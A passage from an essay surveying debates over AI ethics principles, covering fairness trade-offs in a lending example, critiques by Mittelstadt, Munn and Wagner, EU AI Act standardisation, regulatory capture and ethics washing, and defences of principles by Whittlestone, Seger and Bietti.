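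This gap comes from the groups' different default rates, not from a programming error. The share of sound applicants wrongly flagged equals the share of defaulters caught, times the number of wrong flags per correct flag, times the number of defaulters per sound applicant. The first two figures are 0.8 and 0.25 in both groups. The third is 1 in the first group (50 defaulters to 50 sound applicants) and 0.25 in the second (20 to 80), so the share wrongly flagged is 0.2 in the first group and 0.05 in the second. As long as the groups default at different rates and some flags are wrong, the bank cannot equalise the catch rate, the reliability of a flag and the rate of wrongful refusals all at once.

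If the bank makes the two groups equal on one measure, it makes them unequal on another. If it let wrongful refusals in the second group rise to 20% as well, it would refuse 16 sound applicants along with the 16 defaulters, so only half the people flagged in that group would default. If it instead refused 35 people in each group, it would have to lend to at least 15 people in the first group who will default and turn away at least 15 in the second who would repay.

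ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a report from two international standards bodies, covers several of these measures. Demographic parity requires the tool to flag the same share of each group, and predictive equality requires it to flag the same share of sound applicants in each. The bank's tool fails both. The bank can't tell from the instruction "be fair" which equality matters. Naming the measures doesn't end the argument, because the bank can adopt only one policy and each side believes that fairness requires its own measure.

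Mittelstadt concludes that agreeing on a principle does not mean agreeing on the rules derived from it. To turn "be fair" into a rule, the bank has to choose what to equalize, which groups to compare and how large a difference to tolerate. Someone who accepts the principle can reject any of these choices without contradicting themselves. The bank therefore needs a separate reason for each choice, and the fact that most ethics statements endorse justice is not such a reason.

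Mittelstadt expects such disagreements and welcomes them as a sign that people are taking ethics seriously, but he wants a way to work through them. He proposes that companies submit to independent audits and open real products to case studies, so that developers can build up precedents as doctors have. He also points out that states license doctors but not the people who build systems to replace part of a doctor's judgment. He suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, starting with products such as facial recognition for the police.

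### Munn's attack and Lundgren's reply

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes further and calls the principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. The first of these charges builds on Mittelstadt's. For example, the Montreal Declaration's concern for the well-being of "all sentient creatures" gives no way to weigh AI's benefits to people against the harm its carbon emissions do to creatures. The term "sustainability" is so broad that even the oil and gas industry uses AI in the name of sustainability.

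Munn uses "isolated" to mean that the principles sit in an industry and an education system that largely ignore ethics. He cites a survey of more than 200 experienced women in Silicon Valley, 60% of whom reported unwanted sexual advances, and a study of 12 Australian university curricula that found teaching on professionalism but little on the good of society. He uses "toothless" to mean that nobody is penalized for breaking the principles, and that they seldom conflict with what the company already wanted to do. He adds that work on principles is dangerous because it takes money and experts away from better projects.

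The evidence for these claims is uneven. Harassment is a serious ethical failure, but the survey can't show how it affects those companies' software. Munn gives no figures for what organisations spend on principles or what they would otherwise have funded, so the claim about wasted resources is a guess. Some of his alternatives also look like ways of putting the principle of transparency into practice. He recommends datasheets, which record where a dataset came from and what it is suitable for, and model cards, which report how well a model performs for different groups.

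The philosopher Björn Lundgren made a similar objection in a published reply. He argued that most ethics statements already call for transparency and many call for audits, so Munn was "knocking on open doors". Lundgren accepted that many guidelines are poor but accused Munn of picking the bad ones. His main counterexample is a set of guidelines with more than 70 detailed requirements under seven broad principles. One requirement is for developers to balance a system's performance against how well people can understand it, with the guidance that accuracy may matter more in healthcare and explanation more in policing.

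Lundgren used Munn's objection about fairness to defend general principles. Lundgren argued that because no tool can satisfy every measure of fairness, a general principle should leave the measure open, provided that detailed guidelines make the developer choose one, test it and publish the choice. The bank in the example would then have to announce that its flags are equally reliable for both groups and that it wrongly refuses 20% of sound applicants in one group and 5% in the other. This would be clearly better than a promise to be fair, because journalists and applicants could challenge it, but it wouldn't show that the bank had chosen well. Lundgren expects people who dislike a developer's choice to avoid the product, but admits that this works less well when competing products are much alike. It works even less well for loan applicants, since the bank picks the tool.

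Some of Lundgren's examples are vaguer than he allows. He thinks people can determine whether a company has described its system in a way that "enables realistic expectation setting", and he cites a requirement to establish a culture that "strongly promotes ethical behavior". Two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether a company had met either standard. He also concedes that guidelines cannot enforce themselves, but regards enforcement as a job for law or certification. His model is the CE mark, which manufacturers use to certify that their own products meet European requirements. That comparison supports Munn's argument as much as Lundgren's, because the CE mark rests on binding law and the authorities can take falsely marked products off the market.

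The two positions are closer than Munn's title suggests, since both call for specific requirements and accept that someone must enforce them. They differ on whether general principles help people arrive at those requirements. The claim that they do help is part of the wider case for principles.

It may be impossible to translate ethical principles into a benchmark, which combines a dataset with a scoring rule. In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no benchmark could measure whether an AI system is ethical. Such a benchmark would need an answer key. Some researchers have used moral dilemmas for this purpose, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. But philosophers use these cases to expose conflicts between moral theories, so a researcher who marks one answer as correct is taking a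 side. LaCroix and Luccioni would rather ask which values a system reflects and whose values they are.

Their argument counts against an overall score for ethics, but not against narrower tests like the one Lundgren wants. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, but it can estimate its rate of wrongful refusals by running the tool on past borrowers.

### How well principles work in medicine

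Mittelstadt's comparison assumes that principles have worked in medicine. He admits that principlism "has not been an unqualified success" there, and that doctors have been negligent despite established standards. As evidence of its influence, he cites its spread through medical training, policy and professional codes, but he reports no comparison of how doctors behave with and without it.

In his account, law deserves much of the credit. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 set out principles for research on human beings after the Nazi experiments, but American government researchers went on withholding treatment from black men with syphilis in the Tuskegee study for another 25 years, stopping only after the press exposed the study in 1972. Congress then passed the National Research Act of 1974, which set up the commission that wrote the Belmont Report of 1978, a statement of ethical principles. Unlike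 the Nuremberg Code, these principles were backed by review boards, which the act required for much medical research and which could refuse to let a study begin.

This supports Mittelstadt's claim that principles alone guarantee nothing, but it weakens his contrast between medicine and AI. The principles of medicine are just as abstract and also depended on other institutions. Mittelstadt is also comparing an old profession with a very young one. More than a century passed between the American Medical Association's first code and the Belmont Report, while most AI ethics statements were less than three years old when he wrote.

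### Which gaps have narrowed since 2019

The clearest progress is in methods for translating principles into practice. Standards bodies have begun to write technical documents on how companies can carry out or test what a principle only names. By July 2026 the main international committee for AI had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the government of Luxembourg. Its European counterpart had published 18 and was working on 35. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the first standard written to support the AI Act, the European Union's binding law on AI. The standard covers quality management, the procedures a company that provides AI systems uses to check its own work.

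A draft European standard on bias followed in November 2026. According to the German standards institute DIN, its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Under that wording, the bank and its supplier would state which inequalities they wanted to avoid and then check for them. This resembles Lundgren's proposal and has the same weakness, because the companies would still decide much of what "be fair" leaves open.

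Legal accountability has changed more, at least on paper. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists credit scoring that denies people loans among the high-risk uses, so the bank's tool would face strict rules, but these do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline from its research service, says the rules will start on 2 December 2027 for one list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the dates in 2026, partly because the standards weren't ready after the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. A company that follows one of these "harmonised" standards is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, but by October 2026 only the one on quality management was available.

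The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, already apply, and a code of practice helps companies comply with them. One measure in the code requires a company to assign four responsibilities for managing large-scale risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This is far more specific than a principle of accountability. Even so, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report devoted entirely to interpreting that part of the code, identifies this measure as the one most in need of clarification. The report draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and supplies a checklist. Medical boards and committees did similar work on their own principles over many decades. Regulators have also started to question companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November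 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Companies can now also hire outside auditors. Portail Qualité lists a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation and a 2025 one for the bodies that audit and certify such management. These audits concern a company's procedures, so the bank could probably pass one without changing its rates of 20% and 5%.

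Professional norms have developed more slowly. BSI's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026) describes a new European standard for the knowledge, skills and attitudes that an AI ethicist needs. EVS's Estonian edition (2026) took effect on 17 August and lists no related EU directive or regulation. The standard is for ethicists, whereas Mittelstadt wanted to license the developers of high-risk systems. The lack of a common aim has hardly changed. The AI Act imposes duties on the bank and its supplier, but neither has to put the applicant's interests first, as a doctor must put a patient's.

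The move to standards also shifts arguments about contested concepts into technical committees, which are hard for outsiders to follow. The European Commission told a complainant that the minutes of the European AI committee "cannot be shared broadly with the general public", citing data protection and copyright. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the matter, and her office announced in November that she had asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her office had earlier asked whether the Commission would write its own specifications if the committee's standards proved deficient. If the committee settles on a measure of fairness, a loan applicant disadvantaged by it may be unable to find out who argued for it.

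## The view that companies use ethics to hold off law

Critics argue that companies promote ethics in the hope that lawmakers will never pass laws like the EU's AI Act, which has led standards committees to fill in what ethics statements left open. A company that fears a ban on one of its products publishes principles, pays for an ethics centre and offers to test the product for bias. Voters and politicians see that somebody is dealing with the problem, so a law seems less urgent. If lawmakers act anyway, the company has already supplied the vocabulary and the tests, and many of the experts they consult have worked for it or taken its money. This can work even if nobody lies and the principles are good. If the critics are right, companies will welcome ethics and mild rules but fight any law that limits what they can sell, and researchers can check whether they do.

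### Wagner's six conditions

In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) called ethics "the new 'industry self-regulation'", an easy option for companies and for governments that couldn't or wouldn't write laws. His corporate example is Google DeepMind, which had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. On a conference panel, a member of its ethics team repeatedly stressed that the company behaved ethically and blamed the British government for the scandal.

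Wagner's other example is the European Commission, which announced in 2018 that it would base guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asks why the Commission didn't simply call for implementing those rights, since nobody can go to court over a guideline. The Commission also hinted at stricter regulation without saying what would trigger it. In his reading, companies would have to violate the guidelines often and publicly before the Commission made them binding.

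Wagner doesn't reject ethics, but sets six minimum conditions that separate a "thick" approach, which people can take seriously, from a "thin" one. These conditions could be applied to Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how it will test models for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it will add as the models improve. Anthropic revised the policy in May 2025, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that outside observers said the changes weakened several commitments.

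| Wagner's condition | Did Anthropic's policy meet it in May 2025? |
|---|---|
| Early and regular engagement with all relevant stakeholders | Partly. Anthropic consulted outside experts, a much narrower group. |
| A mechanism for independent outside oversight | No. No outside body could object to the revision, demand reasons or impose consequences. |
| Transparent procedures that show why decisions were taken | Partly. Anthropic published the policy and a log of changes, but outsiders relied on its own reports. |
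| A stable, non-arbitrary list of standards, with reasons for the choice | Partly. The standards were fairly specific, but Anthropic could change them alone. |
| No substituting ethics for fundamental or human rights | Probably. The policy deals with catastrophic risks and doesn't claim to replace anyone's rights. |
| A clear statement of how the commitments relate to law, especially in a conflict | Hard to judge. An executive order had revoked federal AI safety requirements in January 2025, which left little American law for the policy to conflict with. |

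The lack of oversight is the most serious failure, because a company that can rewrite its promises on its own can drop any that become inconvenient. But most of Wagner's conditions measure the quality of a process, not its effect on law. A process could meet most of the six conditions and still leave people without a law they would otherwise have had, as in the invented case of the tenant-scoring program. A poor process might have no effect on lawmakers if they don't believe in it.

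### Ochigame's account from the MIT Media Lab

Rodrigo Ochigame (2019) argued in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, published in The Intercept in December, that the whole discussion of ethical AI fitted a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable limits on controversial technologies. Ochigame had worked for 14 months as a graduate student researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, in the group of its director, Joichi Ito, who had helped to run a fund that paid for much early academic work on AI ethics. Ochigame left in August 2019, just after Ito apologised for accepting money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

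Ochigame's most detailed evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, to which the Media Lab belonged. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement for the Judicial Council of California. The state was replacing cash bail with a system that relied more on programs for estimating a defendant's risk. He and several colleagues had studied such programs and opposed their use in deciding whom to jail before trial. The Partnership's draft instead listed minimum requirements for using them responsibly. One colleague complained in an internal email that the draft would "validate the use" of the programs by treating the issue as technical.

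The staff added that many experts believed courts should never detain anyone on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame and his colleagues thought this far too weak and urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ito partly agreed, and told David Siegel, the co-chair of a hedge fund, that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but the Media Lab stayed in. In January 2019 Ochigame sat in on a meeting between Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and the Partnership's founding co-chair. He reports that they discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", although both said they had started with nobler aims.

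Ochigame then distinguishes three options for any technology:

- no legal limits, so that principles and good practices stay voluntary;
- mild limits, which encourage or require technical adjustments that don't seriously reduce profits;
- strict limits, which restrict or ban the use of the technology.

Rodrigo Ochigame argues that the technology industry tends to support voluntary principles or moderate regulation and to oppose laws that restrict or ban a technology, and that talk of ethical AI makes this position look reasonable. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, banned the use of facial recognition by city departments. Microsoft lobbied for milder laws, most notably in Washington state, that would require adjustments such as tests for bias. A principle of fairness leads to such tests, whereas the cities had asked whether the police should be scanning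 faces at all. Ochigame adds that some big companies may prefer a mild law to none, because they can afford specialist teams to comply with it and smaller rivals can't.

The three options improve on the claim that technology companies oppose regulation, which Microsoft could have rebutted by pointing to the bills it supported. They also make the theory harder to refute, since lobbying against a law and lobbying for one can both count as evidence for it. The theory is testable only if critics say in advance which laws they would count as strict. A company that campaigned for a costly limit on its own best-selling product would then be a counterexample.

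The bail case fits the theory less well than facial recognition does. Ochigame says the Partnership could easily make its small concession because none of its major companies sold programs for bail decisions. By the same reasoning, those companies had no sales to protect when they weakened the statement. They may have feared a precedent for other products, or believed that better data would fix the programs.

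### Delay, dilution and absorption

The theory behind these suspicions goes back at least to 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued that companies often benefit from the rules that govern them. A licence requirement, for example, can keep new competitors out. Later scholars extended the idea to overly weak rules and lax enforcement. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture, or industry capture of government, as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and is against the public interest. This definition excludes bad laws that companies had no hand in and good laws that they lobbied for.

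AI regulation is a likely candidate for capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies control most of the resources, and officials know less about it than the companies do. Officials who recognise their ignorance ask for help from people with a stake in the answer. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses this reasoning to warn against hasty laws, so the theory doesn't always support regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that capture need not involve corruption but objects that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out rivals. This is a fair objection to Stigler's version of the theory, but it doesn't answer the critics of corporate ethics, who mostly fear that companies want weak rules.

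Corporate ethics could contribute to capture through delay, dilution or absorption. Delay happens when a company's promise makes a law seem less urgent. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with experiments on voters, activists and government officials. All three groups supported strict environmental law less when they learned of fairly modest voluntary programmes. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. In an article for Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), Malhotra explained that companies signal that they are solving the problem themselves so that stricter regulation looks unnecessary.

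Later experiments found much smaller effects. In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) told some of their more than 2,800 American participants about real corporate efforts. Reading about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for a bottle deposit law. Reading about Walmart's efforts to protect bees slightly increased support for limits on harmful insecticides, by about 3 points out of 100. Those who read about Walmart were more likely to think somebody was already fixing the problem, a belief associated with less support for a law, but they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with more support. When Kim and colleagues repeated the earlier test, in which a whole industry takes part, they found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a comprehension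 check, support for a law fell by less than two points.

The newer results make it doubtful that ethics statements make the public complacent. But Kim and colleagues studied only ordinary citizens, and say they can't tell whether voluntary efforts make companies more credible when they lobby regulators directly. That question is more important for AI, where much of the detail of regulation is settled with little involvement from voters. None of these experiments concerned AI.

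Dilution happens when lawmakers act but adopt the company's terms. A company doesn't need to defeat a law if it can help decide what counts as obeying it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how the members of the European committee that writes the AI Act's technical standards come largely from industry. Academics and campaign groups may join, but many lack the money or don't know that they can.

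A diluted law can even be worse than no law. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe than no standard would. This could happen, for example, if the first company does less safety work because it expects the second to make up the difference. Suitable standards for both companies improve safety and performance in the model. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but the weak rule resembles a lobbying aim that one expert described to Wei and colleagues, which is to move requirements from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that use them.

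Absorption means that companies hire or fund people who might otherwise criticise them. *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics* (Parviainen, 2024) describes a "virtue economy" in which technology companies are the buyers and university ethics labs the suppliers. The labs' independence makes them valuable to the companies, so a company gains little by dictating their conclusions. It may gain more by funding a university and letting respected scholars criticise the industry, as long as it keeps control of its own decisions. Parviainen draws here on work by Thao Phan and colleagues, whose collection *Economies of Virtue* (2022) reprints Ochigame's article.

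Companies can absorb scholars without changing their minds. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people whose sincere views already "happen to line up with theirs". Each of these scholars may be honest, but the views companies like reach more people because they have more money behind them.

### The channels of influence

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about which channels of influence mattered most in American policy. Most of the experts came from American government, universities and think tanks. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

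| Channel | Interviews, of 17 | Examples that the experts gave |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | steering debate towards some harms and away from others; offering company policies as models for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | private meetings, dinners and the work of trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | funding research centres; giving researchers access to computing power |
| Information management | 9 | withholding facts about training data; publicising selected good uses |
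| Status | 7 | officials deferring to admired executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Ethics statements belong mainly under agenda-setting, since the other channels mostly don't depend on companies publishing principles. The experts mentioned Anthropic's scaling policy and the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. One said such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that this isn't always harmful and that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

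Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence companies had. The majority feared weak regulation or none, as Ochigame would expect, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. The interviewer showed the experts a list of channels before asking which mattered, and this may have prompted some answers. The counts also measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how far it changed any law.

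*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study since then. It lists 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, including ethics washing, and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits. Before discussing their disagreements, the two people who labelled each article had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues say they can't show whether any mechanism affected a law.

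Their findings on the arguments against regulation are more relevant to ethics. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. The argument that voluntary pledges should replace binding rules was among the less common. News reports are a poor guide to what companies tell officials in private. Still, these articles, mostly from late 2023 to early 2025, suggest that companies and their allies had by then turned to economic arguments. If so, Wagner and Ochigame described a defence that mattered more in 2018 than it does now.

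### Strategy, drift or sincere belief

Capture, as Wei and colleagues define it, doesn't require a plan. Ochigame does allege one, calling the promotion of ethical AI a "strategic lobbying effort". Some business groups have openly stated that they promote ethics to hold off law, as the United States Chamber of Commerce did in 1924. But Ochigame's documents are at least as consistent with gradual drift as with a plan. In a message before the meeting with Suleyman, Ito wrote that Suleyman had intended the Partnership to be much more substantive, and that it was just taking "the trajectory that these things take".

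Critics can drop the claim that companies intended to hold off law and argue only that their ethics campaign had that effect. They then have to show that lawmakers would probably have passed a stricter law without the campaign, which Ochigame doesn't do. Microsoft, Google and IBM had all announced ethical principles, practices or tools by the end of 2018, and four cities still banned facial recognition the following year.

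Ochigame's testimony is strongest on what he saw himself. Ito's message to Siegel is especially good evidence because Ito wrote it privately, at the time, and against his own interest as a leading promoter of AI ethics. The message shows that an industry-led body softened academic advice. The testimony can't show what executives at Microsoft or Google intended, because Ochigame wasn't at their discussions. He infers their strategy partly from timing, since several companies announced ethics projects in 2018 as scandals broke. But Microsoft published its principles that January, before any of the scandals he lists.

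Ochigame also had a side in the dispute. He says in the article that he volunteered for a prison abolitionist group in the coalition against the bail programs. This may have affected which emails he chose to quote, though it doesn't make them less genuine. A second insider, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, made a similar charge about ethics washing in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), which makes it less likely that what Ochigame saw was peculiar to one laboratory.

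A company that sincerely wanted modest rules would do much of what Ochigame describes, such as publishing principles, building tools to detect bias, supporting a law that required testing, and opposing a ban. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork told him that Microsoft managers had encouraged her early research on fairness because they wanted an advertising system "free of regulatory problems". Her account is also ambiguous, because the managers may have wanted to head off new rules or to obey existing laws against discrimination.

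A sincere company should support the same rule in private as in public, accept an outside enforcer, and keep supporting the rule after the threat of a ban has passed. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly favour regulation are much less supportive in private, which counts against their sincerity. But one of their experts thought some companies do put public safety first, while another suspected that big companies want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors must bear the same costs. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars, and found that companies vary considerably in how they use ethics. A single judgment of the whole industry would therefore be wrong about some companies.

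Regulatory capture requires an outcome against the public interest, so even perfect knowledge of a company's motives wouldn't settle whether capture had occurred. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to encouraging innovation. Ochigame regards mild rules on facial recognition as a victory for Microsoft because he thinks a ban would serve the public better. Someone who wants the police to have accurate facial recognition would see the same rules as a good law that Microsoft happened to support.

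## The defence of principles and of ethics work inside companies

Few defenders of AI ethics would leave companies to police themselves. Most accept that the principles are vague and that some companies hide behind them, but they think the critics draw the wrong conclusion. Lundgren, for example, replied to Munn by arguing for better guidelines. Others point to uses of principles that don't depend on precise wording, and some defend ethics as a discipline but dislike most of what companies do in its name.

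### Principles as a place to start

Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, agree with Mittelstadt that most principles are too general to guide anyone. People of almost any political view can support AI for "the benefit of humanity" because the phrase commits them to so little. Whittlestone and colleagues also can't tell whether the overlap between ethics statements shows deep agreement or only that the issuers read the same papers. But a short list of values gives people from different fields something to work from when they draft standards and laws. Whittlestone and colleagues argue that the next step is to look for tensions, conflicts in which people seem to have to give up some of one value to get more of another.

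In 2018 a House of Lords committee missed the tension between accuracy and explanation when it said it was unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues reply that some programs diagnose diseases more accurately than doctors but can't give a full explanation, and that patients may reasonably prefer the better diagnosis.

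They single out four tensions. Better services may reduce people's privacy, and more accurate predictions may treat some groups unfairly. Personalised services may weaken solidarity, since people who know they are at low risk have less reason to share the costs of those at high risk. Automation may save effort but leave people without skills they value.

The first two can arise together in one hospital. The team's longer report, the Nuffield Foundation's *Ethical and Societal Implications of Data and AI* (2019), describes a hypothetical hospital that gives a company patient records in return for a diagnostic program. It also warns that such programs may work badly for a minority if the developers have little data on it. Invented figures can illustrate the hospital's decision. The hospital has 10,000 patients, including 500 from a small ethnic minority, and one patient in ten in each group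 has a dangerous disease. Doctors detect 70% of cases in both groups. The program detects 90% in the majority but only 60% in the minority. If the company could also collect minority patients' records from other hospitals, the program would detect 80% of the minority's cases.

| Policy | Majority cases found, of 950 | Minority cases found, of 50 | Total | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors only | 665 | 35 | 700 | None |
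| Program for everyone | 855 | 30 | 885 | The company sees the hospital's records |
| Program for the majority, doctors for the minority | 855 | 35 | 890 | The same |
| Program for everyone, with extra minority records | 855 | 40 | 895 | The company also sees minority patients' records from elsewhere |

If the hospital uses the program for everyone, it finds 185 more cases overall than the doctors do, but five fewer in the minority. The third policy avoids that loss without reducing privacy any further, so the hospital didn't have to choose between finding more cases overall and avoiding harm to the minority. The Nuffield Foundation report calls this kind of apparent conflict a false dilemma.

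The fourth policy is harder to judge. It finds five more minority cases than the third, but removing names may not hide people's identities in such a small group. Someone who knew a woman's age, district and ethnicity might be able to pick out her record. This may be what the report calls a dilemma in practice, which comes from the limits of current methods. The hospitals could reduce the risk by training the program on their own computers and sending the company only the resulting adjustments, but the hospital would have to decide whether to wait for that system. In a true dilemma, no amount of time or ingenuity helps. The report's example is Antigone, who can't both bury her brother and obey the king.

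When a choice can't wait, the Nuffield Foundation report advises against relying on cost-benefit analysis alone, because it can hide value judgments. There is no agreed way to weigh five diagnoses against the privacy of hundreds of people. The report recommends public deliberation, in which small groups of citizens, with help from experts, look for a trade-off that respects the rights of the people affected. Those rights matter here because the 9,500 other patients could easily outvote the 500. *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges* (Petersen, 2021) examines the same problem in programs that help judges decide sentences.

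Critics can reply that the word "tension" makes some misconduct look like a difficult choice. Whittlestone and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's work with the Royal Free Hospital in London as a conflict between patients' privacy and the early diagnosis of kidney injury. Wagner criticised the same project because DeepMind had no legal basis for receiving the data. If the law had already settled how far privacy could be limited, DeepMind had no trade-off to make. The Nuffield Foundation report partly anticipates this objection by warning about companies that say they must sacrifice privacy without having looked for an alternative. But someone outside the company needs enough access to check whether it looked for one.

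Greene and colleagues complained that ethics statements rarely consider "not building". Whittlestone and colleagues' approach answers this by including delaying or rejecting a technology among the ways to resolve a tension. It is harder to tell whether the principles themselves contribute anything. In the invented hospital, they would contribute if staff compared the two groups because "fairness" was on a list, but not if the statisticians would have made the comparison anyway.

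### Shared habits and a standard for blame

The researcher Elizabeth Seger argued in 2022 that critics such as Mittelstadt overlook half of what principles do. Her example is the medical principle "do no harm". It seems too obvious to need saying and is too broad to settle whether a doctor may help a patient to die. Medical students still hear it constantly, and Seger thinks this is because it shapes how they see a problem before they consult any rule.

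The law can require a doctor to obtain a patient's consent before an operation, but how the doctor does so depends on the doctor's values. One who thinks "doctor knows best" will obey the rule by getting the signature and moving on, whereas one who believes in patients' autonomy will also make sure that the patient understands the options. Shared values also help when no rule fits the case or there is no time to look one up, as in an emergency.

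Principles also give a profession a standard for blame. A doctor who openly disregarded a patient's welfare would lose the respect of colleagues and might feel ashamed. Seger hopes for something similar in AI, where she thinks the culture mainly rewards efficiency and scale. On this view, the number and precision of the principles hardly matter, provided that developers keep discussing them. This answers the complaint about vagueness, because even vague principles can change what developers are embarrassed to do. But Seger doesn't think principles are enough, and she wants both binding rules to prevent ethics washing and a culture that makes developers willing to follow them.

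Medicine is weak evidence for this argument because review boards and the law were also changing how doctors behaved. Developers may also lack a community that could enforce a norm, since a manager's opinion usually matters more to their careers than other developers' disapproval.

Company culture may reshape ethical principles before they have any effect on it. Ben Green (not the Greene of "Greene and colleagues") collects examples in his introduction to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of the Journal of Social Computing. An engineer at LinkedIn defended fairness as good business, because a biased product appeals to fewer people and limits user growth. This gives the company a reason to be fair to potential customers, but not to protect anyone else. A senior researcher at a technology company told ethnographers that staff would ignore an ethics process that added no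 value and got in their way.

### A promise that others can quote

A published promise can also be useful to people who distrust the company that made it. Employees can cite it when they object to a project, and journalists can compare it with what the company does. Whittlestone and colleagues give the example of pledges not to develop autonomous weapons, which are specific enough to "hold people to account".

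Microsoft promised not to deploy facial recognition in situations "that we believe will put democratic freedoms at risk". Green reports that it nevertheless invested in AnyVision, an Israeli company that he says supported military surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank. He presents the investment as evidence that the promise did not restrain Microsoft. A defender could reply that the promise let critics accuse Microsoft of breaking its word, not just object to the investment. But the phrase "that we believe" let Microsoft decide which situations the promise covered.

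Courts may sometimes help too, because American law penalises companies for deceiving customers, and a published promise can be evidence of deception. Vague boasts are harder to challenge, because courts generally treat them as "puffery" on which no reasonable customer would rely. The tenant-scoring company from the earlier example would therefore take a greater legal risk by making its two-point promise than by promising to be "fair".

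The critics' main reply is that companies know this as well. The European Commission's expert group on AI had 52 members, only four of them ethicists. One of these, Thomas Metzinger, had the task of drafting "red lines" that AI should not cross. According to Green, industry representatives who wanted a "positive vision" removed the red lines. Whittlestone and colleagues concede that a specific principle applies to fewer cases and attracts more opposition. If so, the statements that most organisations are willing to sign will tend to be the hardest to break. Even a specific promise may not last without the independent oversight that Wagner asks for.

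### What "ethics bashing" gets wrong

Ethics bashing means dismissing ethics itself because companies have misused the word. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, says it rests on three mistakes: treating moral philosophy as a cover for bad behaviour, treating it as an alternative to political action, and dismissing it as ivory-tower talk. Her revised article in the 2021 special issue extends the second mistake to critics who contrast ethics with law or justice, such as the human rights expert Philip Alston, who joked at a 2018 conference that he wanted to "strangle ethics".

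Bietti answers that nobody can write a good law without moral reasoning. A legislator who prefers "law" to "ethics" still has to decide, for example, which objection to surveillance by companies that collect personal data matters most. One objection is that people who feel watched censor themselves and don't develop freely. A legislator who finds this convincing might still allow data collection that opens up worthwhile opportunities, such as personalised job offers. If the main problem is discrimination, the law should aim to reduce discriminatory effects. If secret surveillance insults people's equal dignity, the law should perhaps ban nearly all of it.

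Bietti's argument works against anyone who thinks that law can replace moral judgment. It is weaker against critics like Wagner, who complain that nobody can go to court over a guideline. They can agree that every law expresses moral choices and still insist on a law. Bietti also blames legal positivism, the view that what the law is and what it ought to be are separate questions. But positivists can criticise laws on moral grounds too. H. L. A. Hart, one of the best known, thought that separating the two questions made bad laws easier to criticise.

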